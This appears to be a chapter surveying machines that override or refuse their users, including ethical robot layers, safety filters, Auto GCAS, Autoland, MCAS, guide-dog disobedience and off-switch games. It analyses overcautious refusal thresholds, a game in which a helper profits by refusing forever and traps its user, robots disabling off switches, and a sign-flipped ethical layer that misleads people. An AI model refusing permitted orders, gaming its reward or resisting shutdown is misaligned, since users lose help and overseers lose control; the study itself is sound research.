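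Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) combined the two lines of work in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They kept the simulation but wrote the ethical layer's reasoning as explicit logic, which a model checker can examine and the robot can log for later inspection. Their experiments also used a NAO robot to play the person.

### Blocking an object instead of a person

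Many dangers move, and a robot can only estimate where they will go. In *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots*, Kim (2017) programmed Dreamer, a humanoid robot with a torso and two arms, to stop objects that are about to hit someone. In the main experiments, the object was a tennis ball and a printed marker represented the person.

A depth camera tracked both about 30 times a second. From their positions and speeds, the robot predicted a range of places where each might be at each future moment, and from these it calculated the chance that they would touch. To avoid counting the same collision twice, it added up these chances as follows:

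new total = old total + (1 − old total) × chance of contact now, if there has been none so far

For example, if the chance of contact is 20% at the first step, 30% at the second and 20% at the third, the total chance rises from 20% to 44% and then to about 55%. Dreamer intervened if the total would reach 50% within a few seconds. It searched a precomputed set of postures for one that put its shoulder, upper arm, lower arm or hand in the ball's path. It looked first for a posture that let it keep its hand on its current task, and interrupted the task only if it found none. Kim demonstrated blocks with the shoulder, upper arm and lower arm. In another test, Dreamer blocked a wheeled robot that was approaching a real person. These demonstrations do not establish how often the robot would succeed.

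Dreamer could not dither as the e-puck did, because it finished each intervention even if a more urgent collision appeared. It might therefore keep blocking a tennis ball while a heavy cart rolled into somebody. Its threshold has a similar weakness. A 40% chance of being hit by the cart is worse than a 60% chance of being hit by the ball, but only the ball would trigger an intervention. Kim acknowledged that the planner should also account for how severe a collision would be and how much each object matters.

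Blocking the object also avoids most conflict with the person's wishes, because Dreamer does not restrict where they walk. But this only works for dangers that come towards the person, such as a cart approaching from behind, and the objects Dreamer looked for had to be specified in advance.

### Changing one line

To protect people, a robot has to predict what they will do and how they will react to it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed that the same predictions can be used for other purposes. Their experiment imitated a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons. One NAO robot played the person, who did not know which button was correct, and another played an assistant that had this information. The assistant could do nothing, go to either button or point to either button, and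 it assumed that the person would follow its pointing.

The program gave each predicted outcome a score for the person and a score for the assistant, depending on how far each ended up from the wrong button. One line determined which score the assistant maximised:

- With the person's score, it pointed to the correct button when the person headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing.
- With its own score, it went to the correct button itself and blocked the person from reaching it.
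- With the person's score multiplied by −1, it pointed to the wrong button when the person was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if the person was already making a mistake.

Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising, because any program that chooses the highest score can do the opposite if someone reverses the sign of the score. They worry that a manufacturer could insert subtler changes to exploit its customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Cars without explicit ethical rules can also be hacked, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that turning them into weapons would be far harder.

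They did not test that comparison, and it may be overstated. A driverless car already has to predict people's movements to avoid hitting them, so much of the software an attacker would need is already there. The damage also depends on what the protective layer can do. A corrupted layer that can only slow a robot down is less dangerous than one that can push people.

The proposed safeguards also have drawbacks for the user. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield considered different settings for different users an advantage of the ethical layer. Two years later they recommended fixed settings that neither users nor support engineers could change. A user who accepts more risk than the designer expected would then have no way to tell the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield also suggested that a robot could check its rules with a secure server and switch them off if the check failed. In a protective robot,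 that would let an attacker remove the user's protection by making the check fail.

Vanderelst and Winfield also changed their overall conclusion. In the first version of their paper (2016), they advocated ethical robots, provided that laws and governance prevented misuse. By 2018 they seriously doubted that safety-critical machines should make ethical decisions at all, even under strong governance. Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

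In July 2025, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that there probably would not be any for some years. He meant machines that reason with explicit ethical rules. Cars that brake for an obstacle and aircraft that pull up before hitting the ground have protected their users outside the laboratory for years, but they follow much narrower instructions.

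## Taking over the controls at the last safe moment

A car's automatic emergency brake intervenes only when a crash is close, whereas the e-puck's software simulated thirty possible actions and scored each one. Engineers call a component like the brake a safety filter, because it passes the user's commands through unchanged unless they would make an unsafe state unavoidable. This approach is also called run time assurance, as in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction that Kerianne Hobbs co-wrote after working on automatic collision avoidance for the US Air Force.

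The filter predicts where the machine would be a moment after carrying out the user's latest command. It checks whether a fallback manoeuvre started from there, such as braking hard, would still keep the user safe. If so, it lets the command through; otherwise, it switches to the fallback while the fallback still works.

The check has to cover more than the next moment because a command can cause no immediate harm and still remove the last chance to prevent it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of controlling safety-critical machines. When a powered wheelchair rolls towards a staircase, its user is unharmed while it is on the landing, but at some point before the edge the brakes can no longer stop it in time.

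### How far from the stairs

Suppose the wheelchair travels at 2 metres per second, can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, and takes 0.2 seconds to react. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

which gives 0.4 m during the delay and 1.0 m of braking. The filter must therefore act 1.4 m from the edge. At half the speed, 0.45 m is enough.

The figure is right only if the assumption about the brakes is right. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the chair needs 2.4 metres to stop, and a filter set for a dry floor would let it go over the edge at about 1.4 metres per second. The designer could always assume a wet floor and have the chair brake 2.4 metres from the edge. That would be safer, but the chair would also brake for a user on a dry floor who was about to turn into a doorway two metres from the stairs.

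Control barrier functions replace the sudden switch with a limit that tightens gradually. The designer chooses a function *b* of the machine's position and speed that is zero or more as long as the machine can still stay safe. The filter then looks for the command *u* that differs least from the user's:

minimise (*u* − user's command)², subject to: rate of change of *b* ≥ −α × *b*

The condition allows the safety margin *b* to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The designer controls how fast the margin may shrink by choosing the number α (alpha). *Physical AI* (2026) notes in its survey of such methods that the filter leaves a command unchanged if it already meets the condition.

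For the wheelchair, *b* can be the distance to the edge minus the braking distance, or *d* − *v*²/4, if we leave the delay aside for a moment. Since *b* changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/2, where *u* is the acceleration, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 2α*b*/*v* − 2

When *b* reaches zero, this demands full braking. The delay of 0.2 seconds moves every distance 0.4 m further from the edge. A chair that is still travelling at 2 metres per second then faces these limits:

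| Distance to the edge | Gradual filter (α = 1) | Late filter (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 m | May not speed up | No restriction |
| 2.4 m | Must brake at half strength or harder | No restriction |
| 1.6 m | Must brake at 90% strength or harder | May not speed up |
| 1.4 m | Must brake fully | Must brake fully |

The gradual filter gives a smoother ride, but it restricts the user almost two metres earlier. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares several methods by the set of situations in which each leaves the user's command unchanged. A better fallback makes this set larger. With brakes twice as strong, the wheelchair could get within 0.9 m of the edge before braking, although braking that hard might throw the user out of the seat.

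Racing drivers have even less patience with needless braking, since they must drive near the car's physical limits to be fast. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter that changes a human driver's actions as little as possible and does not model the driver's intentions. This avoids errors in guessing what the driver wants, but the filter, like the NAO helper, treats a deliberate approach to danger the same as a mistaken one.

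The filter also needs a rule for giving control back. If the wheelchair's filter took over at 1.40 m and released control at 1.41 m, it could switch back and forth several times a second. *Physical AI* therefore calls for rules that return control safely without excessive switching. It also calls for enough lead time to allow for delays, and for up-to-date estimates of the machine's position.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

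An aircraft can't stop as a wheelchair can, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre that keeps it flying. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes an F-16 student pilot who made a turn at more than 8 g, a force over eight times his normal weight. The blood drained from his brain and he lost consciousness. His instructor repeatedly called "Two recover" over the radio while the jet fell from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the jet rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

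The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which appears to describe the same rescue, adds that the student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics that Lockheed Martin cites. The Air Force was slow to act on these crashes. Shapiro reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that this analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not give accident rates. With the hours included, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack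 aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

The system predicts the jet's path from its position, altitude and performance, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to pull away. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the jet is on a safe path. Lockheed Martin says the manoeuvre comes at the last instant that still prevents impact.

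By a rough calculation, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second would lose about 300 m of height while pulling out at 5 g, the equivalent of the wheelchair's 1.4 m. If it had to roll upright first, it would lose about 140 m more for every second the roll took. The height lost in the pull-out grows with the square of the speed, so at 300 metres per second it would be nearly 700 m.

Shapiro lists three requirements for the system in order of priority:

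1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in air combat and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing crashes is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the design priorities. If it came first, the safest design would pull up during every low pass, and pilots who fly low for a living would want to switch it off. Ranking it last also means that the designers accept some crashes. For example, the system is not supposed to attempt a maneuver that would break up the aircraft, even if that is the only way to miss a mountain.

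Giving priority to avoiding harm could have made the system useless, just as strong harm aversion stopped the forcible rescue of a person who had a 90% chance of surviving without help. Waiting until the last moment avoids this problem because few pilots would then survive without the pull-up. Suppose only 1% would, and the pull-up itself kills 2% of the pilots it is used on. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, while survival rises from 1% to 98%. A machine that subtracted λ times the expected harm would still intervene at any λ below about 4,850, compared with 4.4 for the forcible rescue. A designer who is strongly averse to making things worse therefore has a strong reason to make the machine intervene late.

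A late manoeuvre leaves little room for error. AFRL tested the system on 103 flights, ending in 2010, and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate was probably below about one in 560, though real emergencies may be less orderly than test flights. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths.

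Lockheed Martin also mentions a pilot override. An unconscious pilot cannot use it, so the strongest case for a takeover involves no conflict with the user's wishes. A disoriented pilot is harder to protect, because a pilot who believes the jet is climbing while it dives may cancel the manoeuvre that would save them. Removing the override would protect that pilot, but it would leave others unable to stop a mistaken manoeuvre if the terrain map or the navigation were wrong.

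Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study on the system and found that they generally accepted and trusted it. This fits the second requirement, since a pilot who flies normally should almost never feel the system act.

### Counting the people it saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. AFRL's count is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, up from an earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in which the latest save was in July 2020. When Israel ordered the system for its own F-16s in December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, still gave the total as at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

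These figures come from the system's developers, and each save rests on a judgment that the aircraft would have crashed without it. That is easy to believe when the pilot was unconscious seconds before impact, but less certain when a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The counts also omit needless pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent, so they cannot show how often it works when a pilot needs it.

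By 2016 the Air Force forecast that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16 fleet's remaining service. It has already saved more than 10 lives. According to AFRL, the system moved to the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. His jet had no ground collision avoidance system, and it dropped from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from another pilot woke him. A month later, a Taiwanese F-16 that also lacked the system crashed into the sea. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), engineers had to adapt the system to the older jets' analogue flight controls before it could be used. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the crash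 on its absence, because the system needs data from the jet's mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

Auto GCAS holds the controls for seconds, while Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, can hold them for the rest of the flight. Any occupant can start Autoland with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It uses terrain data, runway dimensions and weather to pick an airport, then flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

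Garmin had in mind accidents in which the pilot becomes unresponsive in flight. An ordinary autopilot can hold a course, but it won't land the plane safely. In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, its pilots stopped answering the radio, and nearly four hours later it crashed, killing all six people on board. A similar crash in Virginia killed four people in 2023. AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash* reports that the autopilot kept that jet flying for nearly two hours after its pilot became unresponsive.

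On 20 December 2025, Autoland handled its first real emergency from start to finish. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed. Niles reports in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* that both pilots remained alert throughout and needed no medical treatment.

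The pilots could have taken back control. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reproduces a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explaining why they left the system flying. The aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions above mountains, nobody knew why the cabin had lost pressure, and Garmin's system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots monitored it and were ready to fly by hand if it malfunctioned.

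Meanwhile, the aircraft kept broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The software had inferred this from the loss of pressure and the continued descent, but stated it as fact. Another pilot nearby heard someone report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency in a muffled voice, apparently through an oxygen mask. The tower controller nonetheless told other traffic that the King Air had no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to everyone else.

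One of the King Air's pilots said over the radio that they could only talk on the emergency frequency. According to the recording described in The Air Current's analysis, they would have had to cancel Autoland to change it. Garmin had designed the controls partly to stop frightened passengers from interfering, and had thought less about what a conscious pilot would need. The automatic call for help therefore gave controllers false information that the pilots could not easily correct. In *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, warns of a related problem, that automatic emergency systems could add to controllers' workload.

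The pilots' choice also raises a question about what Autoland's safety should be compared with. Airliners that land automatically need two or three sets of critical equipment, and regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept a lower standard of reliability for Autoland because a small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed will probably crash. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the system was meant for a "post-catastrophic" event. Neither Garmin nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified Autoland, specified which requirements were relaxed.

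Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autoland landed safely 99 times in 100. For passengers with an unconscious pilot, that would be an enormous improvement. But if a conscious crew would land safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving the system on would make an unsafe landing ten times as likely. The King Air's crew faced ice, mountains and an unexplained fault, so their chances were probably worse than usual, but the certification did not establish that Autoland was safer than they were.

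The flight manual limits the system's use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. It also doesn't mention that the system cannot abandon a bad approach and try again, which a pilot would want to know before deciding to leave it on. The operator answered that the captain may depart from any rule in an emergency, as American regulations allow.

Other pilots disagreed sharply over whether the crew had shown good judgement. The FAA opened an investigation, FlightGlobal reported, and Garmin said it was learning from the event. The crew had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its analysis, which relied on the operator's account of the crew's reasons. The good outcome also doesn't prove that the choice was sound. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only one real activation in October 2026, and one successful landing is compatible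 with almost any failure rate.

### When the sensor is wrong

Unlike the King Air's software, which drew a wrong conclusion about its pilots from a correct measurement, a protective function on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a wrong measurement. This led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

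The function was called MCAS, short for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward. When the aircraft met the oncoming air at a steep angle, the engines tended to push the nose up further. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring that angle.

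On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft's angle was safe. The pilots brought the nose back up with switches on the control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They countered these false interventions more than twenty times before they lost control. MCAS started afresh after every correction and did not use the pilots' repeated resistance as a sign of error.

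The pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the tail's adjustment. A different crew had used them on the Lion Air aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a function they had never heard of while it was forcing the aircraft down. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but at their speed the forces on the tail were too great for them to adjust it by hand. After they restored electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override protects users only if they can tell when they need it and can still control the machine after using it.

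Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one push per high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome that push with the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but that matters little for MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it. The same rule would be more dangerous in Auto GCAS, because shutting down whenever two sources of data disagreed would leave an unconscious pilot near the ground with no protection. Designers therefore have to compare, for each machine, the harm from acting on bad data with the harm from not acting.

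### When users trust the machine too much

Users can also follow a mistaken machine even when they are free to ignore it. In an experiment published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it first took a wrong turn and drove in circles in another room. While each volunteer was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the volunteers could have left through the marked exit they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it take a wrong turn.

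The researchers then had the robot make more obvious mistakes with small groups. In one test, it pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture partly blocking the entrance. Two went in, two stayed beside the robot, and only two left by the way they had come.

Such small groups cannot show how common this behaviour is, and some volunteers may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. In the team's earlier experiments in virtual buildings, people had been much less willing to follow a robot that had already made a mistake. The researchers suggested that people may treat a robot as an authority in a more realistic emergency, under time pressure. In a 2015 study at the University of Hertfordshire, Maha Salem and colleagues found that a home robot's errors made people rate it as less trustworthy but had little effect on whether they carried out its odd requests.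 Designers therefore can't rely on users to correct a machine just because they have seen it fail.

Users can gradually come to trust a safety filter too much. Suppose the wheelchair's filter works 999 times out of 1,000, and its user misjudges the stairs once a year. The filter prevents almost every fall. But if the user comes to rely on it and stops braking for stairs, the filter may have to act a thousand times a year. The user can then expect about one fall a year, as many as if they had no filter and still braked for themselves.

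## Refusing an order when the user does not see the danger

A blind person who works with a guide dog decides when to cross the road by listening at the kerb, and says "forward" when the traffic is moving parallel to the crossing. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* explains that the dog watches for cars the handler may not expect, such as one that runs a red light. If a car is coming, the dog stays where it is until the road is safe. Guide-dog schools call this intelligent disobedience, which means refusing an order because the helper sees a danger that the person giving it does not.

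Pilot Dogs' lesson *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) makes the handler responsible for checking that it is safe to enter the street. The guide dog must evade any car that threatens them during the crossing, and it may refuse to leave the kerb, stop halfway or take a few steps back. Dogs learn to refuse only after they have learned to obey. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes how trainers stage a hazard, such as a car that reverses unexpectedly, and the handler gives an order. A dog that disobeys for the right reason immediately gets praise and a reward.

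*See Spot Guide* (2024) compares a guide dog's skills with those of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and lists intelligent disobedience as only "possible" for the robot. To build this ability, a designer has to decide how likely harm must be before the robot refuses an order.

### How likely harm must be

The simplest rule compares two expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that obeying the order will harm the user, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of a false intervention, which here means refusing a safe order. The machine refuses if

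*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

or, after rearranging, if *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*L* + *c*). If an accident is 100 times as bad as a needless wait, then *L* = 100 and *c* = 1, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or just under 1%. A machine that follows this rule refuses at a 1% chance of harm, where 99 out of 100 refusals are false interventions. If the designer considers an accident 10,000 times as bad as a wait, the machine refuses at a chance of one in 10,000. Protective machines become a nuisance for this reason, even when they estimate the danger correctly.

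By these figures, preventing one accident justifies 99 short waits. But *c* can exceed 1. A robot that refuses the same crossing all morning, rather than for a few seconds, could cause its user to lose a job. False refusals also teach users to ignore real ones. If one false refusal makes the user one percentage point less likely to heed a later refusal that would have prevented the accident, that adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to *c* and doubles the threshold to about 2%.

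Better information lets a robot refuse fewer safe orders without exposing the user to more danger. A robot that estimates a 1% risk at every kerb has to refuse every crossing. If it watches the road for two more seconds, the estimate will fall almost to zero at most kerbs and rise sharply at a few. Filters that take over at the last safe moment intervene needlessly less often, because by then harm is nearly certain unless they act.

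### A game between a user and a guide

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes the guide-dog situation as a two-player mathematical game. The user gives an order, and the helper then either carries it out or disobeys and leaves everything as it was. The game ends when the user reaches the goal or comes to harm.

The user can recognise an order that leads straight to the goal, but cannot tell a harmful order from a harmless one that leads somewhere else. The helper can tell all of these apart. The players receive the following payoffs:

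| Order | If the helper obeys | If the helper disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | User +1, helper 0 | User 0, helper −1 |
| Harms the user | User −1, helper −1 | User 0, helper +1 |
| Does neither | User 0, helper 0 | User 0, helper −1 |

In a one-step game, the helper does best by refusing harmful orders and obeying all others. The paper states in one sentence that the helper refuses harmless orders too, but under these payoffs that would lower its score by a point. When an order that reaches the goal is available, the user gives it and the helper obeys, so the user scores 1 and the helper 0. When no such order is available, the user scores 0 whatever they order.

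Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, which are sets of situations where no order reaches the goal and every harmless order leads to another situation in the same set. An example would be a traffic island surrounded by constant traffic. The helper refuses every order to step into the road and obeys every order to walk along the island, so the user stays safe but never reaches the destination.

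The helper gains a point each time it refuses a harmful order, so it can earn points without limit from a trapped user who keeps trying to leave. It earns nothing on a walk without danger. A helper rewarded for each danger it averts therefore benefits when the danger continues.

Hornig and Mirsky recognise this conflict but argue that the user can force progress. A user who is one step from the goal can keep repeating the order that reaches it. The helper loses a point each time it refuses, so it does better to obey and end the game with 0. This part of the argument is sound. They then conclude that if the goal is reachable, two optimal players will reach it in finite time.

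That conclusion fails in some games where the user starts further from the goal. Suppose the user is two steps away and can give three orders. One is harmless and leads to the last step, and the other two are harmful. The user cannot tell them apart and picks one at random each time. If the helper obeys the harmless order, the user reaches the goal on the next move and the helper scores 0. If it refuses every order, it gains a point for each harmful one and loses a point for each harmless one, so it gains an average of one-third of a point per order, for ever. The helper therefore does best by never letting the user move.

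The user cannot notice this, because two of the three refusals are justified. Repeating a single order puts pressure on the helper only if the user happened to pick the harmless one. If the order is harmful, each repetition earns the helper another point.

A designer could remove this incentive by giving the helper 0 instead of +1 for refusing a harmful order. A helper that refused everything would then lose an average of one-third of a point per order, while one that refused only harmful orders would lose nothing. However, the helper would still obey a harmless order that led into a trap. To prevent that, the designer would have to reward it for the user's arrival. Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that their helper needs no such reward, because it can then focus on safety without knowing the goal. Leaving out the reward would make a guide robot simpler to build, but the robot would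 not be rewarded for steering its user away from a trap.

A trapped user can also still come to harm. Hornig and Mirsky point out that real systems make mistakes, and a trapped user may keep giving harmful orders. If the helper wrongly obeys one harmful order in 100, a user who gives 100 of them has a 63% chance of coming to harm. Their model, however, assumes that dangers never change. Real traffic usually passes, so a user who cannot leave the kerb now can often leave it a minute later.

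### When to leave the decision to the user

In the Intelligent Disobedience Game, the helper knows more about the danger than the user does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that knows less than the user about what the user wants, so it does not know how much the user would value an action it is considering. The robot can act at once, drop the plan, or announce the plan and wait for the user to allow it or press the off switch.

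Suppose the action is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If the robot asks a user who makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.8 × *e* = 0.6 − 1.4*e*

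This is 0.6 if the user never errs, and it is still better than dropping the plan as long as the user errs less than about 43% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never gains by disabling its off switch if its user is perfectly rational, because such a user allows only actions that are good for them and stops only bad ones. This holds however confident the robot is, but its confidence matters when the user can make mistakes. If the action in the example is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 0.97 and asking is worth 0.99 − 1.01*e*, where *e* is the user's error rate. The robot should then ask only if the user errs less than about 2% of the time.

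An extreme case is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler has little idea what the car should do and the car's uncertainty is low. They also modelled a user who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

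Making the robot permanently uncertain does not solve the problem. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was more likely to wait for the user but less useful. Its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

The error rate *e* can mislead the designer of a guide robot, because a user who cannot detect a danger makes all their mistakes when the danger is present. In the same example, suppose the 0.4 is the chance that a silent electric car is coming. A blind user who hears nothing always says "forward", and is wrong 40% of the time. With *e* = 0.4, the formula gives asking a value of +0.04, so it seems slightly better than staying put. But the user allows every crossing, good or bad, so asking is worth −0.2, the same as walking into the road without asking.

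In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a robot and a user who have different information. The robot loses nothing by always leaving the decision to the user if the user has all the relevant information that the robot has, and it never needs to ask if it has all the relevant information that the user has. When each has relevant information the other lacks, always asking can be a mistake even if the user is perfectly rational.

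In one example, an assistant has to delete files on a computer. Only the user knows whether the operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. Old code fails to delete the files on the new system, but new code crashes the computer on the old one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks the user first, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

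Communication can remove the difficulty. Garber and colleagues proved that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. Unlike a dog, a robot could tell its handler that a car is coming from the left and, if there is time, let the handler decide. But in some games, allowing only limited communication made the assistant leave fewer decisions to the user.

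### A robot with the wrong model of its user

The refusal rule uses the chance of harm, *p*, which is a matter of fact that a robot may estimate from its sensors better than the user can. It also uses the losses *L* and *c*, which depend on what the user values, and the robot can easily get these wrong.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that learns what its user values from their orders, then does what it estimates is best, even if the user ordered something else. When users sometimes give bad orders and the robot has the right kind of model, the best such robot serves them better than one that always obeys. The more mistakes users make, the more they eventually gain from its disobedience, although the robot also takes longer to learn what they value.

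The result can reverse if the robot's model of what the user cares about is wrong. Milli and colleagues describe each action by features the user may care about, such as speed or comfort. In their simulations, the user cared about ten features. A robot whose model left out some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the one that always obeyed.

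A guide robot might be built to assume that its user cares only about safety and travel time. Suppose the user orders a slower and slightly riskier route because it passes a friend's house. No weighting of safety and time makes this route the best one, so the robot concludes that the order is a mistake and takes the direct route, even though the order was evidence that its model left out something the user cares about. A robot whose model may be incomplete should therefore obey more often than its own calculations would justify.

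Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. After each one, it estimates the user's values from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action. With their estimation method, the choice of a robot with the right features should match the order nearly every time. If the two differ too often, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

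A guide robot could not safely obey ten orders in a row without checking the traffic. But the argument for obedience concerns what the user wants, so a designer could have the robot follow the user's choice of route and still refuse to step in front of a car. This works only when the user has not noticed the car, and it is harder to decide what the robot should do when the user knows the danger and accepts it.

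### Giving a reason

A robot that explains its refusal gives the user a chance to correct it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five tests that an order should pass before a robot accepts it:

1. Does the robot know how to do it?
2. Is the robot physically able to do it?
3. Can the robot do it now, given its other goals?
4. Does the robot's social role oblige it to do what this person asks?
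5. Is the action permissible?

In one demonstration, a NAO robot stood at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected nothing to stand on, so it refused and told the person why. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it. The program treated the promise as an exception to its safety rule, and the robot walked forward when ordered again.

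In this demonstration, the danger was to the robot, although the rule covers harm to anyone. The rule counts an action as unsafe if it could "possibly" harm someone, however unlikely the harm. Read literally, it would justify refusing almost any order, but the program recognised only the hazards that Briggs and Scheutz had written rules for. The robot also relied on the person's promise to catch it without checking whether they could. A guide robot built to protect users from dangers they do not see would fail if it relied on their assurance that the road was clear.

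Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that there is no point in letting a machine refuse orders if it cannot justify its refusals. They say a justification must show both why the machine made its decision and why a different one was not possible. They also separate refusals the user may override from those the user may not.

A machine can also speak up before an order becomes dangerous. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but works out that the route leads to a crossing its user cannot manage, so it immediately suggests another route. This could keep a user out of a safety trap, but the robot has to infer where the user is going and how they plan to get there, which the helper in the game does not need to know.

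Mirsky also ranks disobedience by how much autonomy the machine has:

| Level | Autonomy | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None, though a malfunction may look like disobedience |
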